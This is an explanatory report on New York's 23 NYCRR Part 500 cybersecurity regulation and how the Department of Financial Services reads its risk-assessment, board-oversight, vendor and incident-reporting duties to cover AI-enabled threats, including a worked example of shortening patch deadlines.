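# New York's Part 500 cybersecurity regulation and its use as the basis for guidance on AI

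## What Part 500 is, whom it binds and how AI came under it

Part 500 is the cybersecurity regulation of the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which licenses and supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms. It appears in the official compilation of New York's rules as 23 NYCRR Part 500. Licensed firms must run a cybersecurity program, protect certain kinds of data, report serious incidents to DFS and file a yearly statement on whether they complied. The regulation took effect on March 1, 2017. DFS rewrote much of it in a Second Amendment, effective November 1, 2023.

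The regulation has no section on artificial intelligence. DFS declined to add one in 2023 and has since used industry letters, which are public letters that explain how it reads existing rules but don't make new ones. In them, DFS tells firms that their existing duties cover the risks of AI. The effect of this guidance depends on what those duties are and whom they bind.

### Who and what the regulation covers

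Part 500 binds what DFS calls "covered entities". DFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500*, adopted in 2023, defines a covered entity as any person operating, or required to operate, under a licence, charter, registration or similar authorization under the state's banking, insurance or financial services law, even if another agency also supervises them. A "person" can be an individual, so the term includes self-employed insurance brokers as well as international banks. In its training slides, *Amended Cybersecurity Regulation*, DFS lists insurers and their agents, banks, trusts, foreign bank branches, mortgage lenders, money transmitters and check cashers. Paul, Weiss' *NYDFS Finalizes Updates to Part 500 Cybersecurity Regulation* adds virtual currency companies.

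The program must protect a firm's information systems and the nonpublic information stored on them. An information system is any distinct set of electronic resources organized to collect, process, keep, share or dispose of electronic information. That wording seems wide enough to take in an AI model running on a bank's own servers. Nonpublic information comes in three kinds:

- business information whose misuse or disclosure would materially harm the firm;
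- information that identifies a person, combined with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, an account or card number, a code that opens a financial account, or biometric records;
- health information, apart from age and gender, that comes from a health care provider or an individual.

A "cybersecurity event" is any attempt to enter an information system without authorization, or to disrupt or misuse the system or its data, even if the attempt fails. Commenters on the original rule objected that this covered every failed attack. DFS kept the definition, reasoning that a firm's program has to deal with failed attempts too, but narrowed some of the duties that depend on it.

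DFS has also resisted attempts to narrow the rule. During the 2023 rewrite, one commenter wanted it to apply only to the part of a business that DFS regulates, and another wanted firms to report only incidents affecting New York residents. Levine's *Reading the Fine Print* quotes the department's replies that an intruder in a system unrelated to finance can reach customer data if the firm has not isolated that system, and that a breach of any customer's information points to a weakness wherever the customer lives. By that reasoning, a firm could hardly leave an AI tool out of its cybersecurity program merely because the tool has nothing to do with lending or insurance.

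### The 2017 rule and the 2023 rewrite

New York agencies answer public comments on a proposed rule in a document called an assessment of public comments. DFS received more than 150 comments on its original proposal. In its *Assessment of Public Comments for New Part 500 to 23 NYCRR*, it accepted one broad complaint, that the draft was too prescriptive, and tied more of the duties to each firm's own risk assessment. It also warned firms not to use the risk assessment for a cost-benefit analysis of acceptable losses.

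Several commenters wanted DFS to drop the minimum standards and either publish guidance or wait for federal rules. DFS refused, saying that "time is of the essence". Although DFS later chose guidance for AI, the two decisions are compatible, because by 2023 there was a regulation for guidance to interpret, which did not exist at the time of the original proposal.

To prepare the rewrite, DFS examined the cybersecurity programs of hundreds of firms and investigated hundreds of incidents they had reported. According to its slides, DFS acted because attackers had become more numerous and more skilled, criminals could now rent ransomware as a service, attacks cost more to clean up, and good defences had become affordable. DFS also found that the overwhelming majority of incidents involved the same common, well-known techniques, and that firms could protect themselves against more than 90 percent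 of the threats they face daily. This partly explains why the Second Amendment mostly adds standard controls and contains little about novel technology.

The department published three drafts. The first, in July 2022, drew more than 300 comments, the second, in November 2022, more than 600, and the third, in June 2023, another 300 or more, for a total above 1,200. WilmerHale, a law firm, judged the final version the most significant change to Part 500 since its enactment. Its new duties arrived in stages:

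| Date | Main duties that began to apply |
|---|---|
| December 1, 2023 | Wider incident reporting, notice of extortion payments, a new form of annual compliance filing |
| April 29, 2024 | Risk assessment at least yearly, broader written policies, yearly penetration tests (authorized attempts to break in), audits for the largest firms |
| November 1, 2024 | Board oversight, encryption, incident response and business continuity plans |
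| May 1, 2025 | Automated scans for weaknesses, tighter access privileges, defences against malicious code |
| November 1, 2025 | Multi-factor authentication for nearly everyone who uses a firm's systems, a complete inventory of those systems |

Multi-factor authentication means proving one's identity in at least two different ways, such as with a password and a physical token. Every stage was in force by the time DFS addressed the most advanced AI models in 2026.

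### A risk assessment above a floor of controls

A firm must base its whole program on a risk assessment, in which it identifies, estimates and ranks the cybersecurity risks that its information systems create. These include risks to customers, other organizations and critical infrastructure as well as to the firm. The firm then designs the program to identify threats, defend against them, detect and respond to events, recover from them and make the required reports. DFS defends this arrangement in its slides as flexible and durable, given how widely its licensees differ in size and business.

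Some controls apply whatever a firm concludes about its own risks. Levine quotes DFS describing its standards as minimum practices for all covered entities "regardless of their risk assessment". Under the vulnerability section, a firm must commission penetration tests at least once a year, but its risk assessment determines how often it scans its systems for weaknesses.

The Second Amendment raised this minimum standard. The 2017 text let a firm choose its access controls "based on its risk assessment". Multi-factor authentication was one option, though it was generally compulsory for people connecting from outside the firm's network. Since November 2025 it has been compulsory for anyone using any of the firm's systems, with a narrower requirement for small firms. DFS also removed the reference to risk assessment from the encryption section. The chief information security officer (CISO),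 the qualified person who runs the program and enforces the firm's cybersecurity policy, may still approve in writing an equally secure alternative to multi-factor authentication, but must review it at least yearly.

None of the minimum controls is specific to AI. Multi-factor authentication and encryption help against all attackers, including those who use AI, but a firm's duty to consider AI itself comes through the risk assessment. That assessment must allow the firm to revise its controls in response to "technological developments and evolving threats". What Part 500 requires of each firm on AI therefore depends heavily on the risks the firm identifies.

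### Large firms and small ones

The Second Amendment places extra duties on large covered entities, called Class A companies, including independent audits, software that watches individual computers for suspicious activity, and centralized logging. A Class A company has at least $20 million in gross revenue in each of the last two fiscal years, counting all of its own business and the New York business of its affiliates (companies under common control with it). It must also have either more than 2,000 employees, averaged over those two years, or more than $1 billion in gross revenue in each of them. Affiliates anywhere in the world count toward the employee and $1 billion thresholds. An affiliate counts toward any of these thresholds only if it shares information systems, cybersecurity resources or some part of a cybersecurity program with the company.

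At the other end is the limited exemption for small businesses. A firm qualifies if it meets any one of these tests:

- fewer than 20 employees and independent contractors, including those of its affiliates;
- less than $7.5 million in gross revenue in each of the last three fiscal years, from all its own business and its affiliates' New York business;
- less than $15 million in year-end total assets, including those of its affiliates.

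The earlier limits were 10 people, $5 million and $10 million. A company has to meet only one of the current limits, so an investment vehicle with 15 staff and a billion dollars in assets could qualify, which is odd for a rule meant to protect valuable targets. Most covered entities fall between the two groups. DFS calls these "standard" companies, and they must comply with everything except the extra Class A requirements.

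A small firm with an exemption is exempt from the whole governance section. It does not need a CISO, a yearly report to its senior governing body or formal oversight by that body (the board of directors or its equivalent or, if there is none, the responsible senior officers). It is also exempt from the sections on vulnerability management, audit trails, secure software development, cybersecurity personnel, encryption and incident response, and from most of the section on monitoring. It must still maintain a program and written policies, assess its risks, limit access to its systems, train its staff, manage outside providers and notify DFS of incidents. A ten-person brokerage therefore has a duty under Part 500 that matches DFS's instruction to include AI in risk assessments, but none that matches its advice that boards learn about AI.

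Licensed employees and agents are also exempt from having their own program to the extent that their principal's program covers them. Firms with neither information systems nor nonpublic information are exempt from most sections but must still conduct a risk assessment.

### The decision not to write an AI section

AI came up in the last round of the rewrite, when DFS assessed the comments on the third draft in 2023. DFS declined to add sections on AI and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but said it expected covered entities to take the cybersecurity risks of AI into account in their risk assessments and programs, according to Alston & Bird's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Artificial-Intelligence-Related Cybersecurity Risks* (2024). Another version of Alston & Bird's analysis adds that DFS would keep monitoring the area and assess whether to amend Part 500 later. Sidley's *New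 York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms the refusal and the expectation but does not mention later amendment, so that point has thinner support.

In practice, AI came under the regulation even though the text did not mention it. DataGuidance's *New York* (2025) described the department's position as a requirement "already baked into existing standards", which DFS might enforce with the powers it had.

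Neither law firm reports a reason for the refusal. The closest DFS came to explaining it was a general remark, quoted by Levine, in the assessment it had published with its third draft in June 2023. The department said that prescribing certain technologies would limit firms' ability to use their own risk assessments to work out what protection they need, and that it generally tries "to avoid mandating the use of specific techniques or technologies".

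This only partly explains the refusal. Requiring every bank to buy an AI system to detect intruders would plainly violate the principle, but requiring every bank to keep a list of the AI systems it uses would not, and DFS was then writing a similar inventory requirement for information systems in general. The principle is also not absolute, given how the same amendment treated multi-factor authentication. Speed was probably another reason. The Second Amendment took sixteen months from first draft to adoption and another two years to phase in, whereas DFS can publish a letter as soon as it has decided what to say.

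### The letters that followed

DFS has since issued the following letters bearing on AI. In each, it said it was not imposing new requirements, though that may not hold in practice.

- October 16, 2024, on AI risks in general. DFS named four threats, two of them from attackers: AI-enabled social engineering, such as deepfaked voices and video that trick staff into handing over money or access, and AI-enhanced attacks, which are faster, larger and within reach of less skilled criminals (Data Privacy + Security Insider's *NYDFS Issues Industry Letter on Risks Arising from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists both). The other two, which McDermott Will & Emery's *NYDFS Issues Letter Highlighting Cybersecurity Risks of AI* describes, come with firms' own use of AI: the exposure or theft of the nonpublic information that AI systems hold, and breaches at the vendors on which those systems depend.
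- October 21, 2025, on outside providers. The letter covers the whole relationship from due diligence to termination, according to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services NYDFS Clarifies Expectations* (2025), and Mondaq's *NY Department of Financial Services Signals Increased Scrutiny* lists AI among the outsourced services that prompted it.
- May 21, 2026, two letters at once, as Willkie's *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks from Frontier AI* (2026) reports. One concerns "frontier AI models", by which DFS means models that make finding and exploiting software weaknesses faster, larger in scale and more potent; the other sets out measures for a "heightened threat environment", when cybersecurity risks are significantly elevated and likely to affect a firm's systems, data or operations.
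- September 10, 2026, on risk assessments. DFS gave frontier AI models as an example of a development that may require a firm to update its assessment, and WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Risk Assessments* (2026) counts this as the department's seventh cybersecurity letter since January.

In the week before December 7, 2026, DFS also issued a request for information on AI agents that deal with consumers or act for them in financial services. One of its four groups of questions concerns the cybersecurity risks these agents pose. Acting Superintendent Kaitlin Asrow said the answers would inform future policy, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026).

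## Risk assessment, board oversight and the controls that follow

When criminals gain a more capable AI model, what Part 500 requires of a firm changes through the firm's own risk assessment rather than automatically. According to Sidley, section 500.9 requires the firm to update the assessment when its cyber risk changes materially, section 500.2(b) requires it to base its cybersecurity program on the assessment, and section 500.3 requires the same for its written policies and procedures.

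### When a firm must update its assessment

The 2017 rule already required a periodic risk assessment. A firm had to update it "as reasonably necessary" to address changes to its information systems, nonpublic information or business operations, according to the final text in Arnold & Porter's *Redline Comparison of Revised Proposed 23 NYCRR 500 and Final 23 NYCRR* (2017). These are all internal to the firm, so a bank where none of them had changed could argue that it had nothing to update, even if attackers had become much better at breaking in.

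DFS removed that list in its Second Amendment. A firm must now review and update its assessment at least once a year and whenever "a change in the business or technology causes a material change" to its cyber risk. The wording leaves open whose technology has to change. A firm could read it as covering only its own technology, in which case a new AI model used by someone else would not count.

The rest of the regulation supports a wider reading. The 2017 definition of "risk assessment" was circular, since it referred only to the assessment that section 500.9 required. The current definition includes an analysis of threats, and a firm can hardly analyse threats without looking at what attackers can do. The clause about responding to "technological developments and evolving threats" also supports the wider reading. It appears word for word in the 2017 text, so it was always broad enough to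 cover AI. The clause itself contains no deadline, but the Second Amendment supplied one.

DFS has taken the wider reading in its letters. According to Alston & Bird, it told firms in 2024 to assess the AI threats named in its letter and weaknesses in AI applications themselves. In May 2026 it told CISOs to update their assessments for frontier AI models. DFS defines these models by what they can do and names no products, so each firm has to work out which models qualify.

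According to WilmerHale, the September 2026 DFS letter gives four examples of changes that may be material: frontier AI models, a major system migration, a merger or acquisition, and a significant outsourcing arrangement. A firm makes the last three changes itself, but a new AI model can alter its risk without the firm doing anything. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* similarly says the launch of powerful models "can necessitate" an update. On either account, a launch is a reason to check whether the risk has changed, and the duty to update depends on whether it has.

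Most of the September letter is about methods for assessing risk. DFS had found firms using inconsistent methods and overlooking connected risks. *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure* (Pape, 2026) describes one such case, in which several critical functions depend on one provider. DFS wants a repeatable method scaled to the firm, so a self-employed broker's assessment can look very different from a Class A company's. It also expects a firm to show how the assessment shaped its controls, any substitutes for them and any decision to accept a risk.

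Section 500.9(b), which DFS did not change in 2023, allows firms to accept risks. A firm must write down its criteria for rating threats and for judging whether its existing controls are adequate, and must set out how it will mitigate "or accept" each risk it identifies. The minimum controls still apply, but beyond them a firm can record a new AI threat, decide that its existing defences are adequate and add nothing further.

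### What the CISO reports and what the board must do

Section 500.4 requires the CISO to report in writing on the cybersecurity program at least once a year to the firm's senior governing body, such as its board. The report covers, where applicable, the security of the firm's data and systems, its policies, its material cybersecurity risks, the program's overall effectiveness and the year's material cybersecurity events. The Second Amendment added plans for fixing material inadequacies. Between these reports, the CISO must "timely report" to the senior governing body or senior officers on material cybersecurity issues, such as significant events or significant changes to the program.

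The senior governing body must oversee how the firm manages cybersecurity risk. The regulation lists four tasks as part of this:

- having enough understanding of cybersecurity to exercise oversight, which may include using advisors;
- requiring management to develop, implement and maintain the program;
- regularly receiving and reviewing management's reports on cybersecurity;
- confirming that management has allocated sufficient resources.

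The understanding requirement was disputed. A draft that the New York State Department of Financial Services (2022) published in November 2022 would have required boards to have "sufficient expertise and knowledge", or to take advice from people who did. It would also have required the board itself to approve the cybersecurity policy every year. Critics objected that approving such policies would distract boards, was not a proper board function and required expertise that directors lacked.

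DFS called these arguments "unpersuasive" in its June 2023 assessment of comments, which Levine quotes at length. It replied that cybersecurity risks "pervade every area" that a board oversees, and that a board lacking knowledge could use advisors. It added that under general corporate law the duty of loyalty already forbids directors from consciously ignoring red flags. DFS also defended language giving the CISO authority to direct sufficient resources, but denied that this was a "blank check".

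The critics nevertheless got much of what they wanted. The adopted text replaces "sufficient expertise and knowledge" with "sufficient understanding" and lets a senior officer approve the policy instead of the board. It drops the language on the CISO's authority, keeping only the board's duty to confirm that management has provided enough resources. The change on expertise may be smaller than it sounds, because the 2022 draft also let boards rely on advisors.

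DFS has since restored some of this through its letters. In the 2024 letter, it said that the senior governing body should also receive training on AI risks. Alston & Bird finds it atypical for a regulator to prescribe specific cybersecurity training for a board, and reads the letter as implying that directors need this training to have "sufficient understanding" of AI risks. In October 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025), DFS said that directors and senior officers must be able to offer a "credible challenge" to management's cybersecurity decisions.

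The "credible challenge" reading follows fairly naturally from the text, since a board that cannot question its CISO provides little oversight. The training reading has weaker support. Section 500.4 does not mention training and lets a board use advisors, and the general training duty in section 500.14 covers "all personnel", which does not obviously include outside directors.

### What DFS reads into each control

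The 2024 letter deals mainly with deception and data, while the May 2026 letters deal mainly with software flaws. The table shows the regulation's text beside how the letters apply it to AI. It draws on Alston & Bird and Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Issues Industry Letter on Cybersecurity* (2024) for the 2024 letter, and on Sidley for the 2026 letters.

| Control and section | What the text requires | How DFS applies it to AI | Letter |
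|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication, 500.12 | At least two kinds of proof of identity | Avoid text-message codes and voice or video checks that a deepfake could pass; consider digital certificates and physical security keys | 2024 |
| Training for everyone, 500.14 | Yearly training that includes social engineering | Cover AI risks and deepfakes, with mock attacks by voice and video | 2024 |
| Training for security staff, 500.10 | Training sufficient for the relevant risks | Cover how attackers use AI and how defenders can | 2024 |
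| Monitoring, 500.14 | Monitor authorized users and detect misuse of nonpublic information | Watch for unusual queries to AI tools; block queries that could expose nonpublic information to public ones | 2024 |
| Data disposal, 500.13 | Periodic disposal of personal and health data the firm no longer needs | Include data used to train AI | 2024 |
| Inventory, 500.13 | A complete inventory of information systems | Identify the systems that rely on AI; keep an inventory of data as well | 2024 |
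| Patching, 500.5 | "Timely" repair of weaknesses, with priority set by risk | Review whether repair deadlines need to be shorter | May 2026 |
| Secure programming, 500.8 | Procedures for writing software securely and for testing outside software | Consider extra testing of AI-written code, including human oversight, before it goes live | May 2026 |
| Logging and alerts, 500.14 | Risk-based monitoring for unauthorized access | Check that logs and alerts are adequate for the heightened threat | May 2026 |

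Some of these readings add little to the regulation's text. A firm must train its staff against social engineering and update the training for the risks it has identified, so the training should cover deepfakes once the firm's risk assessment includes them. Similarly, Section 500.8 covers software developed inside or outside the firm, so it applies to AI-written code in either category.

DFS goes further in its reading of the authentication requirement. It discourages authentication by voice, which the rule presumably permits, since the definition of multi-factor authentication accepts any "biometric characteristic" as a factor. Its advice against text messages has more support, because in 2023 it deleted them from the definition's examples of an acceptable factor, though it did not ban them. In 2024 it also suggested technology that checks whether a fingerprint or other biometric comes from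 a live person. The May 2026 guidance recommends authentication that resists phishing, and strong identity checks when someone enrols a new device or other factor, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments*.

The monitoring duty in section 500.14 concerns authorized users, whom the regulation defines as people who take part in the firm's business and have permission to use its systems. An employee who pastes customer records into a public chatbot clearly meets that definition. Because a stranger who tries to get account details from the firm's own chatbot does not, DFS would do better to rely in that case on the general duty in section 500.2(b) to detect cybersecurity events.

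Mayer Brown says that DFS went "a step further" than the rule in calling for data inventories. The rule's text supports this. Section 500.13 requires a list of systems, including details such as each system's owner, location and sensitivity, but not a separate list of the data. The disposal duty has an exception for information that a firm cannot reasonably single out because of how the firm stores it. A firm might try to invoke this exception for customer data it has already used to train a model, since deleting the original file would not necessarily remove what the model learned from it.

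The May 2026 guidance goes furthest beyond the regulation's text in what it recommends to ordinary firms. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's list of the recommended measures, DFS advises regulated firms in general to use software that monitors individual computers, which Part 500 requires only of Class A companies. DFS acknowledges that these best practices may go "beyond the explicit minimum controls", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *NYDFS issues guidance in a heightened cybersecurity environment* (2026).

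Frontier models affect patching more directly than any other control, and the duty to patch is fairly new. The corresponding section of the 2017 rule required firms to test for weaknesses but did not expressly require them to fix what they found. The Second Amendment added that duty without specifying a number of days. In May 2026 DFS urged firms to "expeditiously" repair flaws that attackers are already known to exploit, especially in systems exposed to the internet, and to reassess how they rate the seriousness of known flaws. DFS said that whether a firm needs to repair flaws faster in general depends on its updated risk assessment.

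### An example: shortening a patching deadline

A hypothetical insurer has 600 employees and $300 million in revenue, which makes it too small to be a Class A company and too large for the small-business exemption. Each year, about 24 critical flaws become public in the software on its internet-facing systems. Its policy gives staff 30 days to patch each one. In its last assessment, finished on March 1, the insurer assumed that attackers need about 25 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack. If it always patches on the last permitted day, each flaw leaves it exposed for 5 days, for a total of 120 days a year, counting each flaw separately.

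On June 1 the CISO learns of a new AI model that can do the attackers' work in one day. Under the 30-day deadline, the insurer is now exposed to each flaw for 29 days. The yearly total across all flaws is 696 days, nearly six times as many as before. The insurer hasn't changed its own systems, but the CISO concludes that its cyber risk has changed materially, so Section 500.9 requires an updated assessment.

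The insurer cuts the deadline for internet-facing systems to 5 days, which lowers the yearly total to 96. It keeps the 30-day deadline for internal systems, which attackers can't reach directly. The insurer updates its written vulnerability policy to reflect the new assessment, as sections 500.3 and 500.5 require, and a senior officer approves the change.

The faster schedule needs three more engineers, at $500,000 a year. The CISO reports all this to the board without waiting for the yearly report, because such a large cut in the deadline is arguably a significant change to the program. The directors ask whether staff can test patches properly in 5 days and whether some systems are too old to patch at all. They then confirm that management has budgeted for the engineers.

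Part 500 does not prescribe any of these numbers, and the insurer could have defended either 3 days or 10 as "timely". The move to shorter deadlines is realistic, though. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that recent models generate working attacks far faster than people can, which pushes the time between a flaw's discovery and an attack toward zero. Insurance Journal (2026), citing Reuters, reported that in May 2026 US cybersecurity officials were considering sharply shorter deadlines for fixing critical flaws in government systems because of AI-equipped hackers.

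### Who decides what is material

The outcome in the example depends on the CISO's judgment on June 1. Part 500 doesn't define "material", and the firm makes the first decision about whether a change qualifies and bears the cost if it decides that it does. If the insurer had decided that the new model made no material difference, it could have waited until the following March to update its assessment. About 18 more critical flaws would have appeared in those nine months, and the insurer's exposure to them would have totaled 522 days under the old deadline, compared with 72 under the new one.

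The firm has similar freedom when it chooses controls. DFS says that whether to adopt the May 2026 measures "depends on the unique circumstances and operations of an organization", as quoted by Willkie (2026). This flexibility makes sense for a three-person brokerage that rents all its software and has few patches to install, but it also lets a firm with hundreds of exposed servers conclude that its old deadlines are adequate.

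DFS considered stronger checks on that judgment and dropped them. The 2022 draft would have required Class A companies to use outside experts for a risk assessment at least every three years and external auditors for a yearly audit of the program. It would also have required CISOs to tell the board promptly about updates to the assessment, and firms to report material problems found in testing to the board and senior management. The final rule lets a Class A company use its own internal auditors if they are free to make independent decisions. Because the company designs its audits based on its risk assessment, one that underestimates its risks may also audit itself too lightly.

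DFS mostly reviews compliance after the fact. A firm must give DFS its cybersecurity records on request, and each year it must either certify that it materially complied or admit that it did not. Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks* suggests that an updated risk assessment may be among the first things examiners ask for. Davis Wright Tremaine expects examiners to ask whether firms have tightened their patching deadlines. It also cites evidence that would make a finding of "no material change" hard to defend, including a report by the security company CrowdStrike of an 89 percent yearly rise in attacks by adversaries who use AI. Since DFS has now named frontier models in several letters, a firm can hardly claim to have overlooked them, but it can still say that it considered them and judged the effect on its own systems to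 be small.

Gradual progress in AI makes that judgment harder. Data Protection Report expects each new model to raise the general level of threat until the "heightened" environment becomes the normal one. A firm that looks at every release separately might find each only slightly more dangerous than the last and never find a material change, even though the threat grew substantially over the year. The yearly update is the main protection against this, provided the firm compares the current threat with the one in its last assessment, not just with last month's model.

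## Outside providers and incident notification

A firm that patches its own systems faster still depends on how quickly its suppliers patch theirs. Section 500.11 makes each covered entity responsible for how it chooses and supervises the outside companies that handle its data, and section 500.17 requires it to report its own serious incidents and any at those companies. Part 500 binds the suppliers themselves only if DFS licenses them too.

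### Which AI suppliers count

Section 500.11 applies to a "third-party service provider". DFS's Second Amendment defines this as a person that meets four conditions:

- it is not an affiliate of the covered entity;
- it is not a governmental entity;
- it provides services to the covered entity;
- through those services, it maintains or processes nonpublic information or has permission to access it.

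A "person" means an individual or an entity, so the provider is the company that supplies an AI system, not the system itself.

A vendor whose chatbot handles an insurer's claims files meets all four conditions, because claims files typically contain health information or names with Social Security numbers. The fourth condition is not met by a company whose model only summarizes published accounts for a bank's analysts, or by a developer whose model runs entirely on the bank's own servers and sends nothing back. The bank must still consider both models in its risk assessment, but it doesn't have to treat their suppliers as providers. It would have to treat the summarization company as a provider if it let its analysts include client records in their questions to that company.

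A model run by the bank's parent company fails the first condition because the parent is an affiliate, so section 500.11 does not apply to it. Affiliation depends on control, meaning the power to direct another company's management and policies, so an AI start-up in which the bank holds only a small stake would normally still be an outside provider. Most of the bank's other duties under Part 500 still apply to the parent's model. In the early 2024 version of its *Cybersecurity Resource Center*, a web page that answers common questions, DFS says that a firm must address the risks from its affiliates in its risk assessment, program and policies. An incident at an affiliate can also be reportable.

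The definition less clearly covers suppliers further down the chain. The chatbot vendor may send the claims files to a model that another company runs. That company processes nonpublic information, but it arguably provides its services to the vendor and not to the insurer. If so, it fails the third condition. DFS calls such companies "fourth parties". They matter a lot for AI because many vendors can build their products on the same developer's model.

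### What section 500.11 requires

A covered entity must have written policies and procedures, based on its risk assessment, for securing the systems and data that its providers can access. Small firms are not exempt from this requirement.

The policies start with identifying providers and assessing the risk each one presents. In its October 2025 letter, *Guidance on Managing Risks Related to Third-Party Service Providers*, DFS suggests classifying providers by their access to systems, the sensitivity of the data, their location and how critical the service is. A chatbot vendor that holds claims files and can log in to the claims system would rank near the top for risk.

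The firm then sets minimum cybersecurity practices that a provider must meet to do business with it, and does due diligence to check whether the provider's practices are adequate. A provider that is itself a covered entity may offer its certificate of compliance with Part 500, but DFS says that relying solely on the certificate is not adequate due diligence. DFS also says in the October letter that qualified staff need to interpret providers' answers to questionnaires and ask follow-up questions.

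After the contract begins, the firm must periodically reassess each provider based on the risk it presents and whether its practices are still adequate. DFS suggests asking for updates on how the provider manages software flaws and checking how it patches them. These checks matter more once AI has shortened the time attackers need to exploit them.

The policies must also include guidelines on four subjects, where they apply:

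- the provider's access controls, including multi-factor authentication;
- its encryption of nonpublic information;
- notice to the firm of any cybersecurity event that directly affects the firm's systems, or its nonpublic information in the provider's hands;
- representations and warranties about the provider's cybersecurity policies.

These are guidelines for "due diligence and/or contractual protections", so the text does not strictly require a contract term on each subject. A firm could, for example, inspect a vendor's encryption instead of getting a promise about it. DFS has also said that section 500.11 creates no "one-size-fits-all solution" and that the firm must choose appropriate controls for each provider. However, DFS gives having no procedures at all as an example of noncompliance serious enough that a firm must admit it in its yearly filing.

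### What the letters add for AI vendors

DFS has mostly dealt with AI vendors by suggesting contract terms. According to Alston & Bird, the October 2024 letter called for additional representations and warranties where providers use AI. DFS also asked firms to consider requiring providers to use the enhanced privacy, security and confidentiality options that AI products offer. In the October 2025 letter, DFS added that firms should consider a clause on acceptable uses of AI and on whether the provider may use the firm's data to train AI models or disclose that data to others.

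An AI warranty fits easily within the fourth subject above. The training clause has less support in section 500.11, which concerns the security of data more than how a provider uses it. The clause is still sensible advice, because DFS recommends certified destruction of data at the end of a contract, which may be too late if a model has already trained on it.

Many firms will struggle to get these terms. DFS concedes in a footnote that providers often draft their own service agreements and that firms "may not always have sufficient leverage" to negotiate. It suggests that such firms still seek basic protections, share less data, replace sensitive details with tokens and plan to reduce their dependence on the provider. A small brokerage buying access to a large developer's model is probably in this position, and limiting the data it sends may be the only one of these measures fully within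 its control.

A firm with weak bargaining power over a vendor is still responsible for compliance. DFS says in the October letter that firms "may not delegate responsibility for compliance", after observing that some had outsourced critical compliance tasks without proper oversight by boards or senior officers. It cites its 2023 action against the lender OneMain. According to American Banker's *New York says banks are responsible for vendors' cyber risk*, a payments vendor had given old account numbers to new customers without first purging them, which let some customers see other people's private information. No AI was involved, but an insurer would be in much the same position if its vendor's chatbot showed one claimant another's file.

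#### Suppliers behind the supplier

In its October letter, DFS recommends that providers disclose any subcontractors with access to the firm's systems or data, and that the firm be able to reject them, though it admits that Part 500 does not require this. Sidley reports that DFS went further in May 2026, advising firms to maintain "dependency maps", which trace the suppliers their operations rely on, and to coordinate with critical providers and "material downstream providers". Davis Wright Tremaine adds that DFS advised firms to validate the code they get from others and to tell providers specifically what they must do about software flaws.

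Sidley connects this advice to section 500.11. For downstream suppliers, section 500.16 is probably a better basis. It requires a firm's business continuity plan to identify "third parties that are necessary to the continued operations" of its information systems, without limiting these to direct providers or companies that handle nonpublic information. But small firms are exempt from section 500.16, so for them the dependency map is closer to a recommendation than a requirement.

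The department's September 2026 question about several critical functions depending on one provider was new to its vendor guidance, according to Pape. The October letter covered how critical each service was and whether alternatives existed, but only for one provider at a time. Suppose an insurer buys a claims chatbot, a fraud detector and a coding assistant from three vendors, all running on the same developer's model. Each vendor might look replaceable, yet a breach or outage at the developer could stop all three services at once. The insurer would notice this only by combining the May letter's downstream tracing with the September question.

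#### The August 2026 alert and the role of boards

In August 2026, attackers were exploiting a known flaw in software that IT departments and outside IT contractors use to monitor and manage computers. On August 11, DFS told firms to identify immediately whether they or any provider used the software, according to Cooley's *NYDFS Issues Real-Time Alert on Software Exploitation*. It also told them to look for signs of a break-in, confirm that patches were in place and report incidents as Part 500 requires. DFS later acknowledged that the flaw had affected some of the firms it regulates, according to Pape's *New York bank regulator says vendor flaw hit its firms* (2026).

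The DFS resource center lists alerts about individual software flaws and compromises going back to the SolarWinds attack in December 2020. Cooley therefore seems to overstate the change when it calls the real-time alert a notable departure from the department's usual approach.

The alert also probably did not give boards a new duty, despite the headline of Pape (2026), *New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech*. As Cooley describes it, DFS expected firms to stay actively engaged in managing cybersecurity risk, including by overseeing their providers. Cooley traces senior-level responsibility to the October 2025 letter, in which DFS had already said that boards and senior officers "must engage actively" in managing that risk. The expectation may be hard to meet. Pape reports that many banks can't say what software their IT provider runs, and cites a survey in which only 58 percent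 of community and midsize banks had the right to audit that provider.

### When a firm must notify DFS

A firm does not have to report every cybersecurity event, only a "cybersecurity incident". This is an event at the firm, an affiliate or a third-party service provider that meets any one of three tests:

- it affects the firm and requires the firm to notify a government body, self-regulatory agency or other supervisory body;
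- it is reasonably likely to materially harm a material part of the firm's normal operations;
- it results in the deployment of ransomware within a material part of the firm's information systems.

The first test depends on other laws. Banks, for example, must tell their federal regulators of a serious breach within 36 hours (Pape 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). New York's data breach law often requires notice to certain state bodies when personal data is stolen. The third test applies only to the covered entity's own systems. If ransomware shuts down an AI vendor but doesn't reach those systems, the entity has to apply the other two tests.

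An attack can be reportable even if it fails, though DFS expects that most failed attacks won't be. It says a firm might consider whether handling the attack took far more than its ordinary resources, such as exceptional attention from senior staff. AI could make this standard harder to apply. If AI-assisted attacks become common, firms will handle them with ordinary resources and come to see them as routine, including some that would have alarmed them a year earlier.

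The firm must notify DFS "as promptly as possible" and no later than 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred. It must promptly provide any information that DFS requests and keep DFS updated on material changes and new information. If someone makes an extortion payment in connection with a cybersecurity event involving the firm, the firm must notify DFS within 24 hours of the payment. Within 30 days of the payment, it must explain in writing why payment was necessary, what alternatives it considered, how it looked for them, and how it checked that the payment was lawful, including under US sanctions rules.

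DFS wants early notice so that it can identify attackers' techniques and respond quickly to new threats. In its 2023 assessment of comments, quoted by Levine, it wrote that notice "should not be delayed for any reason", but accepted that the first report may contain only limited information. Early notice, even if incomplete, makes sense when attackers use AI to repeat a successful attack against many firms, because a warning is most useful before they attack the next firm.

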